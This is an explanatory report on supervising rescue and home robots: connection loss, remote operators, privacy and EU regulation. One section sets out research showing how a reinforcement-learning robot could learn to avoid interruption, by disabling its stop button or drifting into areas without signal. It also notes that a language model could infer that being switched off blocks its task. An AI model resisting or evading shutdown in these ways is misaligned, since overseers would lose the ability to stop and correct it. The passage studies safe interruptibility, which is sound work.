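A home robot at the University of Hertfordshire stops when its wireless emergency stop disconnects, as Robot House's *Releasing the emergency stop* explains. This rule makes sense in a house, where the signal should be reliable and people are nearby. A search robot with the same rule would stop when it lost the signal at the first bend in a tunnel, possibly blocking the only passage, and could not report what it had found.

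Rescue teams can delay the loss of contact by dropping relays along the route that pass the signal along. A robot out of range of the last relay still has no connection, and one failed relay can cut off everything beyond it. If five relays each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Team CSIRO Data61's robots bid for the job of dropping a relay as they did for other tasks, so the job went to a robot that was well placed and had a relay on board.

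The team's robots could also carry data back themselves. Robinson and colleagues describe a synchronisation task in which a robot drives towards the base until it has uploaded everything it recorded and downloaded everything new. The robot only needs to come within signal range. Robots also exchange data when in contact with each other, so one can carry a second robot's findings back while the second keeps exploring.

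These trips take time away from the search. A robot that is 200 metres beyond the last relay and drives at half a metre per second needs 6 minutes and 40 seconds to regain contact and the same time to return, so the round trip takes 22% of a one-hour mission. The trip is worth making if the robot has found a survivor, but if it has only mapped two more empty rooms, it should probably continue searching.

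A robot that has lost contact also keeps following instructions that may be out of date. Suppose a supervisor sends it to search an office, and a worker then reports that everyone had gone to the canteen. Nobody can redirect the robot until it returns. A time limit on each task would bring it back sooner, but it would have to travel more.

Team CSIRO Data61's robots turned back when their batteries ran low, but a fixed threshold can be too low for a long or difficult route. If a robot used 35% of its charge to get in, turning back at 20% would leave it stranded. It should turn back while it still has the estimated charge for the return trip plus a reserve. With a 10% reserve, this robot should turn back at 45%, or earlier if the way back is uphill. In some missions, the supervisor might decide not to bring the robot back, because it could be more useful as a relay or beside a survivor.

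The supervisor therefore has to settle several questions before the robot leaves:

- How long should the robot wait before it treats silence as a lost connection?
- Should it then continue, return to the last place with a signal, or stay where it is?
- Which findings are important enough to bring back immediately?
- At what charge should it turn back, and may it sacrifice itself to keep searching?
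- Where may it stop without blocking a passage?
- Which actions does it need a person's approval for, even if this means waiting?

What a robot should do when it loses contact depends on its task. A robot exploring an empty tunnel can usually carry on. But a robot pulling a valve lever beside a shock-sensitive gas, as at the German chemical plant, should stay still if the video fails, because nobody can check what the next movement would do.

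### When a home robot loses its remote operator

In a home, the connection is more likely to fail in the middle of a delicate task. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) describes remote operators as guiding NEO through chores it does not yet know. If the connection drops, the robot therefore has to take over when it is least competent.

It should not try to finish the chore. Suppose an operator is guiding NEO's hand, with a full glass in it, towards a shelf. A reasonable sequence would be:

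1. The robot notices that new commands have stopped arriving. If its hand is moving at 0.3 metres per second and it waits a full second to be sure, the hand travels 30 centimetres on the last command. If it waits only a twentieth of a second, it may stop every time the Wi-Fi falters.
2. It discards the last command, brings the hand to rest and keeps its balance.
3. If the connection does not return soon, it uses a simple skill of its own to put the glass on the nearest clear surface.
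4. If it cannot do so safely, it stands still and asks anyone in the room to take the glass.

Some robot arms already perform the first two steps. If an arm loses its connection to the computer controlling it, it slows to a stop and holds its position, according to Flexiv's *Loss of Connection*. Holding still is a good safe state for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid with a four-hour battery can do it only until the battery runs out, and one that froze while filling a sink would leave the tap running. NEO has both Wi-Fi and 5G, so its operator could stay in contact over 5G if the home's internet failed, but the robot would still need a plan for losing both.

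The connection may also fail at the operator's end, for instance if the headset loses track of the operator's hands. Extend Robotics' *Safety Utilities* describes a system that stops the robot if this happens or if the operator's hand moves too fast.

Reconnecting can be dangerous because the situation may have changed while the robot was waiting. The operator may have lowered an arm, or a child may have come into the kitchen. Extend Robotics' system follows only the relative movement of the operator's hand, so the robot's arm does not jump to the hand's new position. Flexiv's arm needs a new command to switch its control mode back on. Robot House warns that its robot may keep its old destination after an emergency stop and head there as soon as someone resets it. Anyone should be able to stop a home robot, but whoever restarts it should know why it stopped, check the room and clear its old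 goal first.

### How a robot could learn to avoid being stopped

A robot that improves by reinforcement learning may treat stops as part of its task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 point for bringing boxes in from outside. Half of the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Outdoor work then earns 0.5 points on average, ignoring the time needed to go out, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes, even though its owner still considers the outdoor work more important.

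Here the robot only becomes less useful. If it could disable its stop button, it would have a reason to do that instead, because it would then earn the full point outdoors. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a simulated test of this, in which a safe robot should leave the button alone. A badly designed reward can also lead a robot to get itself switched off, if it expects to lose points by continuing.

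Orseau and Armstrong wanted a robot that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's policy, π, with another one, π_INT, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the edge". The robot's behaviour is then a mixture of the two:

θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

Here I is 1 when someone presses the button and 0 otherwise (it can also take values in between), and θ is the probability that the robot obeys. A policy is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 on some schedule while the robot still learns to act, in the long run, as well as the best possible policy would if nobody ever interrupted it again. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any replacement policy.

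Whether a robot meets this definition depends on how it learns. Suppose the outdoor robot can stay indoors, which is worth 6 points, or go to a yard, where carrying on is worth 10 and being shut down is worth 0. Someone shuts it down on half of its visits to the yard, and a reward that comes one step later counts for 90% of its value.

- Q-learning judges a step by the best action available next, whether or not the robot got to take it. It values going to the yard at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot goes out.
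- Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually came next, including any forced shutdown. It values the yard at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5, so the robot stays in.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the modified update uses an action the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one. They also proved that an idealised agent, far more capable than any real computer, can be safely interruptible, so great intelligence does not by itself make a learner resist being stopped.

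Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to solve the problem by deleting interrupted runs from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a robot disables its stop button in 100 runs and leaves it alone in another 100, of which people interrupt 50. Deleting those 50 leaves 150 runs, and the robot disables the button in 100 of them. A policy trained to copy the remaining runs would disable the button two-thirds of the time, up from half.

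### What the theory leaves open for current robots

The definition allows a robot to ignore some stops, which it has to do at first because a robot that always stopped at the warehouse door would never learn what was outside. In one schedule that works for Q-learning, the probability θ that the robot obeys a stop can be 1 − 1/log(t) after t steps. After a million steps, the robot would still ignore the button about 7% of the time. Holding the button down would soon work, because the robot has a new chance of obeying at every step. The learning method can remove a robot's reason to avoid the button, but no manufacturer should accept an emergency stop that doesn't work every time.

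The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can return to every situation and try every action again and again, which a robot that has fallen down a shaft cannot do. The proof covers only interruptions that replace the robot's action. If an owner picks up a robot that is trying to carry on cleaning and puts it in a cupboard, Q-learning treats being in the cupboard as the result of trying to clean, and learns from it like any other result.

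Robots driven by language models fit the theory even less well. Developers often train such models with policy-gradient methods, which are not safely interruptible without changes, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods of this general type could easily be made safely interruptible. The model in a home robot may not learn while it works, in which case an interruption does not change the model. But the manufacturer may later train a new version on recordings from thousands of homes, including the interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that interruptions may similarly change the joint policy that a server learns for all the robots it controls.

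A language model may also be able to infer from its instructions and general knowledge, without ever having been interrupted, that it cannot clear the table if someone switches it off. The 2016 proofs do not cover this case, because they concern only what a robot learns from being interrupted. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) accordingly treats its subject as one part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building an advanced system that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

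Orseau and Armstrong also do not cover stops that the robot knows about in advance, such as an hour of maintenance every night at 2:00. The robot should prepare for such a stop, for example by not putting a pan on the stove at 1:55, without trying to prevent or postpone it. This may require a completely different solution.

Engineers can keep the stop outside the model's control so that stopping the robot doesn't depend on the model. Digit's onboard safety computer can step in if the main control system makes a bad decision. A humanoid needs working balance software to stop safely, but that software can be separate from the language model, so the safety computer could disconnect the model and let the robot kneel.

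This arrangement protects the stop only once the signal reaches the robot. If a search robot is rewarded for covering new ground and supervisors often interrupt it within radio range, it could learn to prefer tunnels without a signal. Its stop button would still work, and its route would look like ordinary exploration on the map.

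## Remote operators inside private homes

A remote operator who can stop a home robot can also watch the people in the home. Two companies offer home robots that rely on remote operators. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoids to clean customers' homes for an hour at a time, so its cameras are there only during the visit. 1X sells or rents its robot NEO to customers who keep it at home, and they have to keep deciding when an operator may look through its cameras.

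### How a Tau cleaning visit works

Tau began offering its service to the public in late July 2026, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Customers join a waiting list, and those who receive an invitation code can book a one-hour visit. The robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash, as Broderick (2026) reports in *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*. A visit goes roughly as follows:

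1. While booking, the customer decides whether the robot may enter bedrooms and bathrooms, which are otherwise off limits. The customer can also exclude any other room, area or object.
2. The operator receives these instructions before the visit.
3. The robots arrive by minivan. Tau usually sends two, and a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI, according to Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*.
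4. The operator sees a live picture from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, and can talk to the customer through a speaker. Tau has disabled the microphones, so the operator cannot hear a reply.
5. Afterwards, Tau uses the video to write a record of what the robot cleaned, how long it took and what went wrong. It keeps this record for seven years, and the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion.

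Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told KTVU that a human operator and AI jointly control each humanoid. How much each controls depends on the chore. To make a bed or fold laundry, the robot copies a human pilot's motions, which sensors transmit to it. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl says the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. Both details come from an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises.

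The magazine's reporter booked a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment, and Tau waived the charge. A second visit went better, although the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping, which an operator who cannot hear the room could easily miss.

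The service is still small. Koch said Tau had eight humanoids and used most of them for development. By early November it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, or about two a day since the launch. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) gave the launch price as $30 an hour. By November, Tau was charging $100 for a single visit and $60 for a weekly visit with two robots, which was still $30 per robot. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption of home humanoids to take years.

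### NEO's Expert Mode

1X calls its remote help Expert Mode and uses recordings of the sessions to train NEO. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The owner uses an app to choose the chores and schedule the operator, who steers NEO with a virtual-reality headset. 1X has said owners can mark no-go zones, have people blurred in the operator's view and block any session they have not approved. *The NEO Robot*, a post on a personal blog, also lists scheduled sessions and visual indicators among the promised controls. In a reply quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the company said it does not sell the data or use it to build customer profiles, and that customers can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

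The two companies make different choices about almost everything an operator can see or keep:

| | NEO | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the home | Permanent | One-hour visits |
| Start of remote control | Owner approves each session | Customer books a visit |
| Sound | Robot has microphones | Microphones disabled |
| People in the picture | Owner can have them blurred for the operator | Faces stay unblurred in recordings |
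| Bedrooms and bathrooms | Owner can make them no-go zones | Off limits unless the customer includes them |
| Use of recordings for training | Owner can opt out | Compulsory, with deletion on request |

Tau's defaults are stricter about rooms and sound, while 1X's are more flexible about training. But opting out of training does not stop an operator from seeing the home. Live viewing, storage and model training are separate uses of the video, and a customer might reasonably accept the first but refuse the other two.

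No-go zones also restrict a robot's movement more than its view, since a robot in a hallway can see through an open bedroom door. At Tau, the operator has to remember and follow the customer's instructions. The website Boxmining describes 1X's zones as places that operators "cannot enter", which implies that software would stop the robot. That would not depend on the operator's memory, but the software would need the robot's exact location, and an updated map if someone moves the furniture.

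Blurring has a similar weakness. If the software blurs a person in 99% of video frames, then at 30 frames a second, 18 of the 1,800 frames in each minute would show the person clearly, and one may be enough to recognise a face. Blurring also removes information that an operator needs for safety, such as whether a child is looking at the robot or about to run past it. A solid outline would protect privacy better than a light blur and still show where the person is.

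### Whether NEO is in homes, and what it does alone

NEO was due to reach American homes at the end of 2026, but as of early December it is unconfirmed that any customer has one. In October, *1X NEO Review (2026)* still described the robot as available for pre-order (Mchunu, 2026), which requires a $200 deposit according to Mielnik. Later that month, a Компьютерра headline announced that humanoids had finally arrived in flats, but its description of NEO mentions only that the robot is on sale. None of these accounts describes a NEO at work in a customer's home.

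NEO can reportedly do only simple tasks on its own. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, written while 1X was taking early orders, gives opening a door as an example and suggests that NEO probably can't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds. Its software may have improved considerably since then, but even a long list of skills doesn't show how often the robot succeeds in an unfamiliar home.

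The best data on that question come from another company, Figure, based in California. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without any new training. Figure describes the test in *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Helix 2.5 is the neural network that controls the robot, and "zero-shot" means the robot had no practice in those homes or with the objects in the test.

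*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) describes how Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, a large dataset of human behaviour. Figure then produced a separate policy for each of three chores, using recordings of those chores from other places. For comparison, it trained three more policies on the same recordings but without Index.

| Chore | What counted as success | With Index | Without Index |
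|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last result as 9% instead of 8%, a discrepancy that 박 points out. The robot had one minute for each toy and three for each towel, and it earned no credit for a partly finished chore. If a person had to intervene for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* also reports.

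The strict rules make the robot look worse at individual movements than it is. A 40% chance of collecting all 14 toys would mean a 94% chance with each one, if the chance were the same for every toy. An owner might not mind picking up the last toy. But failures add up across chores. If success at each of the three chores is independent, the robot would complete all of them on only about 17% of evenings (0.62 × 0.40 × 0.67), and someone would have to finish at least one chore on the other evenings.

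The combined figure of 56% also gives a toy left under the sofa the same weight as a robot that someone had to stop before it hurt a person. The second kind of failure matters much more to a company deciding whether to leave a robot alone with a family.

Some of Figure's competitors dispute that its model generalises at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The results do support the narrower claim that the robot could often do a practised chore in new rooms and with new objects. They don't show whether it could do a chore it had never practised, such as loading a dishwasher. Figure ran the test, chose the chores and judged the results itself, so a repeat by outsiders would be stronger evidence than further trials by the company. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) also sees progress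 but a substantial gap between such results and dependable housework.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presented a four-minute dishwasher task as the most complex one a humanoid had completed autonomously. But 박 notes that Helix 02 relied on data from the place where it would work. A robot sold to thousands of households would need either such data from each kitchen or the ability to work in new homes without it. Until it has that ability, operators will have to handle the tasks it can't.

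### What the resident and the operator can each do

The resident can see a toddler coming up behind the robot, smell something burning and tell whether a vase is valuable, while the operator can see the gripper close up and usually knows what the robot is about to do. Neither can see the other's view, so if the operator is about to throw away a letter that looks like rubbish, the resident may not realise until it is in the bin.

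An operator and a resident can correct each other only if they can communicate, and Tau's privacy rule makes this harder by keeping the microphones off. The operator can warn the resident to step back but cannot hear the resident shout "stop". Waving works only in front of a camera. NEO's microphones avoid this problem but may pick up family conversations. A possible compromise is for the robot itself to recognise a few words, such as "stop", and send no other sound out of the house.

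Turning off the microphones also limits software that detects danger. The separate monitor proposed in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* could then react to a hand signal but not to a voice.

The resident has most of the power to refuse. Customers of both companies can exclude rooms, and NEO's owner can reject a session. Operators also need some power to refuse, so that one who sees a frayed cable beside a wet floor can decline to mop there, even if the customer has asked for it and the hour is running out. The operator may also be the only person who notices that a resident has collapsed, and would need to know whom to call.

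A resident who goes out gives up most of this. The operator then has nobody to ask about the letter, and nobody can help if the robot falls or loses its connection. An adult who stays in can deal with these problems, but supervising the cleaning reduces the time the customer saves.

### Visitors, children and people who need care

A guest may not know that someone is watching through the robot's cameras. Once told, the guest can leave or ask the host to end the session, but will already have been recorded. KTVU describes how a client can have footage deleted, so a guest who wants this would probably have to ask the host.

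Tau promises never to run recorded faces through facial recognition, and it does not match people across visits. This protects guests from identification but makes it hard for Tau to find every recording of someone who wants to be removed. The guest would have to supply the address and date of each visit. A host could prevent most of these problems by scheduling the robot for when nobody else is there and telling anyone who arrives early about it.

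Children are harder to protect because they may treat the robot as a toy or a friend. When an operator speaks through it, a child might not understand that the voice belongs to an adult stranger. Teenagers understand this, but they may not have access to the app that parents use to approve sessions. A household member who is away could also use the app to look into the home against the wishes of the people there. A sign that remote control is active helps only if everyone present knows what it means and can end the session.

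People who depend on care may have the least control over whether a remote operator watches them. A person confined to bed cannot leave the camera's view or reach a button on the robot's back, and refusing the operator might mean going without lunch. A person with dementia may agree to a session and forget ten minutes later that anyone is watching. In these cases, a relative's approval in the morning is a poor substitute for asking the person again before helping them wash or dress. The operator could also turn the robot's cameras away until the person needs help.

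### Recordings kept for training

Critics object most often to the surveillance itself. *The NEO Robot* compares Expert Mode with the way Tesla collected driving data from its customers' cars, but points out that NEO's cameras let a stranger see into the owner's most private spaces. *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, cites cameras, microphones and remote operation as a privacy hazard. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view and mentions no actual harm at the time of the launch.

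The companies reply that they need the data. Børnich says 1X cannot improve NEO without it. Tau is unusually direct, saying of its video, "It is the training data". It tells customers that it makes no separate, sanitised copy, and that the only way it knows to reach full autonomy is through real work in real homes.

Figure's test casts some doubt on how much of this data has to come from customers, because the gain from Index required no recordings from the 30 homes. According to 腾讯科技, Index grows by about 35 minutes of recorded human experience every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording continuously. Privacy remains a problem because the people who make these recordings also have homes and families. But a company can recruit and pay them to record themselves, whereas customers have to accept the cameras as part of the service.

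A company may still need operator recordings of mistakes that only a robot makes, such as a gripper slipping off a drawer handle. It could keep those few seconds and delete the rest of each recording. It would then have less data about ordinary movements, but also fewer images of faces and family photographs to protect.

Tau allows customers to delete their footage, but says it cannot remove an individual visit once it is in the training process or "un-train" a finished model. Suppose a robot cleans a flat on Monday, Tau adds the video to its training data on Wednesday, and the customer notices on Friday that a medical letter was on the table. Tau says it would not use the video again, but the video would already be in the training process. If Tau held every recording for two weeks before using it, the customer would have had time to ask for its deletion. The model might not have memorised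 the letter, but nobody could easily prove that to the customer.

Who can view a recording matters as much as how long it is kept. Tau's live operator is one person, but supervisors and support staff can see footage after a complaint or a safety problem. Engineers and the contractors who store and process the data also have access. Tau says that it does not sell personal information. A customer who is comfortable with the live operator may not have considered that an engineer could watch the same footage six months later.

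1X's *Privacy Policy* (version of 27 October 2025) covers information collected through the company's website and other interactions with it. It explains cookies, payments and job applications, but does not mention NEO's cameras, operators or recordings. 1X made its promises about blurring and opting out in interviews and replies to journalists. Buyers need those promises in a document that also states how long 1X keeps video, who can see it and what happens to it if the company is sold.

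### Hijackers and search warrants

A stolen password can expose the pictures from an ordinary security camera, but with NEO it could also let an intruder move and handle things inside the home. The robot can carry about 25 kilograms, according to the manufacturer's figure cited by Mchunu, and BGR says opening a door is one of the few tasks it can do alone. TechRadar reports fears of a "remote-controlled ransack" of the home, and a commenter quoted by InsideEVs considers a remote-controlled robot more a security risk than a privacy concern.

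Børnich acknowledges that a breach is always possible and says 1X has several layers of protection to prevent harm to people. One of the promised protections, the owner's approval, could be checked by a company's server or by the robot itself. Anyone who takes over the server can skip a check made there. If the robot requires a code from the owner's phone, a thief with an operator's password still cannot start a session. This second design is safer, but an attacker who can send the robot a false software update could remove that check too.

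A remote attacker cannot see through a lens cover or turn on a robot whose power switch physically disconnects the battery. But a robot without power also cannot do the dishes while everyone is at work. Switching the robot off may be a sensible default at night and on holiday.

Another objection is that police could use the robot to search a home. A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar imagines officers arriving at 1X's office with a warrant and ordering an operator to search the owner's wallet with the robot while the owner is out. 1X's policy for its website allows it to share personal information with the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate to comply with the law. Whether a court could order a company to search someone's belongings with a robot, rather than hand over stored information, is a separate legal question. If the company needed a code from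 the owner's phone to start a session, it at least could not carry out the search without the owner knowing.

### The people behind the headsets

Critics also fear that home robots will replace local cleaners with poorly paid workers far away. 1X's operators are vetted employees in the United States, according to Boxmining. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't address pay, hours or what happens to operators once their recordings have made the robot autonomous.

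Tau's prices give a rough idea of what it can afford. If each of two robots has its own operator, a weekly visit brings in $30 per operator for an hour of cleaning. At an assumed wage of $25, only $5 per robot would be left for the van, repairs and everyone else's salary, and paying operators to wait between visits would use up even that. Over the longer term, Tau has to pay operators less, charge more or have each operator supervise several robots.

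Weinzierl defends the service by arguing that cleaning has high turnover, a high risk of injury and few people who want to do it. Remote work would spare people the chemicals, the wet floors and the heavy lifting. But an operator who makes a bed by performing the movements still uses their arms as a cleaner would, though without the weight of the duvet, and possibly for many homes in a row. Tau could measure whether this causes fewer injuries than ordinary cleaning by comparing injury rates, breaks and turnover in the two jobs.

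Operators also see things they did not choose to see, such as family arguments or a person who has undressed, forgetting the robot is there. A customer can end a session at any time, and an operator should be able to do the same without losing pay. Companies need to monitor operators closely to protect customers, but this puts the operators under surveillance too.

### Demonstrations that hide the operator

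A video of a humanoid folding a shirt looks much the same whether software or a person is moving its hands. InsideEVs cites a post that accuses 1X of "deception" because an operator controlled every chore in one demonstration of NEO. Boxmining disagrees and credits the company with being open about its operators. Both views can be partly right, since a company may answer every question honestly while short clips of its robot circulate without any mention of an operator.

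Tau is open about using a human operator but vague about how much that person does. "Jointly controlled" could mean that a person directs every movement while software keeps the robot upright, or that a person watches it mop and occasionally corrects it. Tau also introduces its robots by name on its website, and describes one, Chelsea, as having a "strong suit" in kitchens and bathrooms. Customers could easily credit the robot with its operator's skill, and then trust it too much when the software is in control.

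Better disclosure would be simple. A video could label each chore to show whether a person was steering the robot, correcting it or only watching. A company could publish the share of each chore that its robot completes without help, as Figure did when it counted every safety intervention as a failure. Operators could introduce themselves through the robot's speaker at the start of a home visit, which would inform guests and children much more clearly than a coloured light.

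### Promised safeguards and tested ones

Tests so far have mostly concerned housework. Neither Figure's trials nor Tau's two visits to the MIT Technology Review reporter were meant to test whether an operator could get around a customer's privacy settings.

Most of the privacy controls are therefore still promises, though outsiders could check them with fairly simple tests:

| Safeguard | Promised by | Possible test |
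|---|---|---|
| Owner's approval of sessions | 1X | Try to connect with a valid operator account but no approval |
| No-go areas | 1X and Tau | Order an operator to enter one, and check what the cameras record through open doors |
| Blurring of people | 1X | Count clear frames as people crouch, turn and pass a mirror |
| Disabled microphones | Tau | Inspect the hardware and the data leaving the robot |
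| Deletion on request | Tau | Have an auditor search stored and training data for a deleted visit |
| No facial recognition | Tau | Have an auditor inspect the software that processes the video |

Showing that the robots are physically safe would take far more visits than anyone has reported. Even if nobody had been injured in 200 cleanings, the true injury rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5% per visit. For a weekly customer, that would mean an injury about every 15 months. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 visits without an injury. At two visits a day, Tau would need roughly 40 years.

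## What laws and safety standards require

The European Union has begun to regulate supervised robots before anyone has reliable figures on injuries. Its main rules are in a machinery law and an artificial intelligence law, and an amendment in July 2026 changed how the two apply together. The United States relies mostly on general product and workplace law, while China is writing standards specifically for humanoids.

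### The supervisor in the EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movements. The Regulation adds a "supervisor" for autonomous mobile machinery and a "supervisory function" that lets this person receive information remotely and give limited orders. It calls this surveillance "non permanent", so the supervisor does not have to watch all the time.

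Where a supervisory function is relevant, it must meet these requirements:

- It gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- It alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- It lets the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and nothing else.
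- It allows those actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- If the function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

The list of permitted actions is much shorter than what rescue supervisors do, and does not include setting a waypoint to explore a side tunnel or marking a priority region. Someone who guides a machine by remote control is legally a "driver" and subject to different rules. An operator who marks a region and lets the robots choose their own routes does not fit neatly into either role.

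The last requirement could cause problems for robots working underground. Team CSIRO Data61's robots kept searching after they lost contact with the base. They could still do so if an "active" function only has to be switched on, but if it has to be able to deliver alerts and orders, they would have to stop at the first bend without a signal, possibly in the only passage. A manufacturer could argue that remote supervision is not "relevant" to a robot built to work out of contact, but the text does not settle this.

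The rules for remote-controlled machines are closer to what a home robot needs. The machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time, which the Regulation does not set. An immediate stop could be unsafe for a humanoid holding a hot pan, but the same provision requires devices that prevent dangerous operation, which favours a controlled stop. The machine must respond only to its intended control units, and manufacturers must prevent unauthorised use of the controls where necessary.

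An autonomous machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders. It must have a fenced working area or sensors that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both, though only the sensors are practical in a kitchen.

### Whether the Regulation covers each robot

A fire service's tracked robot is machinery under the Regulation. The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for the police or military, but has no general exemption for rescue equipment. It exempts machines for nuclear installations only if complying with it could undermine nuclear safety. Drones mostly come under aviation law.

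In Europe, the research exemption covers only machines designed for temporary use in laboratories. A group that builds a robot and puts it into service for its own use counts as its manufacturer, so a university team that took a search robot it had built to a collapsed building would have a manufacturer's duties.

Rescuers also improvise, as they did with the arm extension at the German chemical plant. Under the Regulation, an unplanned change like this is a "substantial modification" only if it creates or increases a risk and requires new protective measures. Whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties, which few crews would have time to consider during an emergency.

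Whether the Regulation covers home humanoids is less clear. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. NEO has Wi-Fi and 5G, so it would be radio equipment if 1X sold it in Europe, and it does household chores, as a dishwasher or robot vacuum cleaner does. But it also walks, lifts heavy objects and could fall on someone, which are the kinds of hazard machinery law is meant to control. The Regulation does not define "household appliance", so both readings are possible.

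If NEO is an appliance, the radio equipment rules still require it to be safe, but they do not require anything like the supervisory function. A robot that a company like Tau brings to clean a customer's home is easier to classify as machinery because it is professional equipment, so two similar humanoids could fall under different rules even in the same home.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

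The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a more general rule on human oversight. The first three paragraphs of Article 14 require that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider, usually the manufacturer, builds these measures in or specifies what the organisation using the system must do.

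The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. **Understand and monitor the system.** Overseers must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, and to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. For a search robot, this should include driving smoothly through a passage it has already explored.
2. **Remain aware of automation bias.** This is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
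3. **Interpret its output correctly.** A supervisor has to know, for example, whether a confidence of 80% means that the robot is right 80% of the time.
4. **Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** Nobody can reverse some physical actions, such as spilling hot oil, so for these the supervisor needs a chance to object beforehand.
5. **Intervene or stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Cutting the power to a standing humanoid would probably not satisfy this.

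The clause on automation bias is the weakest because it requires only that supervisors be aware of the problem, not that they be protected from it. Most participants in the University of California experiment deferred to the robot even though they had been warned that it might be wrong. A warning in a training course might satisfy the clause without making supervisors better at catching mistakes.

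The fifth paragraph requires two people to verify certain remote biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, with some exceptions. This requirement would rarely matter for rescue or home robots.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A remote operator's employer could therefore have to provide training, while an owner supervising the same robot at home would not need any.

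### When a robot is high-risk, and what changed in July 2026

A robot can become high-risk under the AI Act in two ways, the first of which is through its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses. One is recognising emotions, which could cover a home robot that judges its owner's mood from their face. Another is setting priorities for sending out emergency services, which could cover software that decides which trapped person rescuers should reach first. Exploring a building and folding laundry are not on the list.

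The second is through product safety law. A robot's AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" that perform safety functions. An example would be a trained network that detects a child and stops the robot. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers can dispute whether the term covers a network they train in advance and then leave unchanged.

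A manufacturer may be able to avoid this category by running safety functions in conventional software on a separate computer. That would be a useful incentive, since the separation also keeps the stop function outside the AI model's control. A home robot classed as an appliance would probably avoid the category too, because manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

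| Why the system is high-risk | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Product safety law listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

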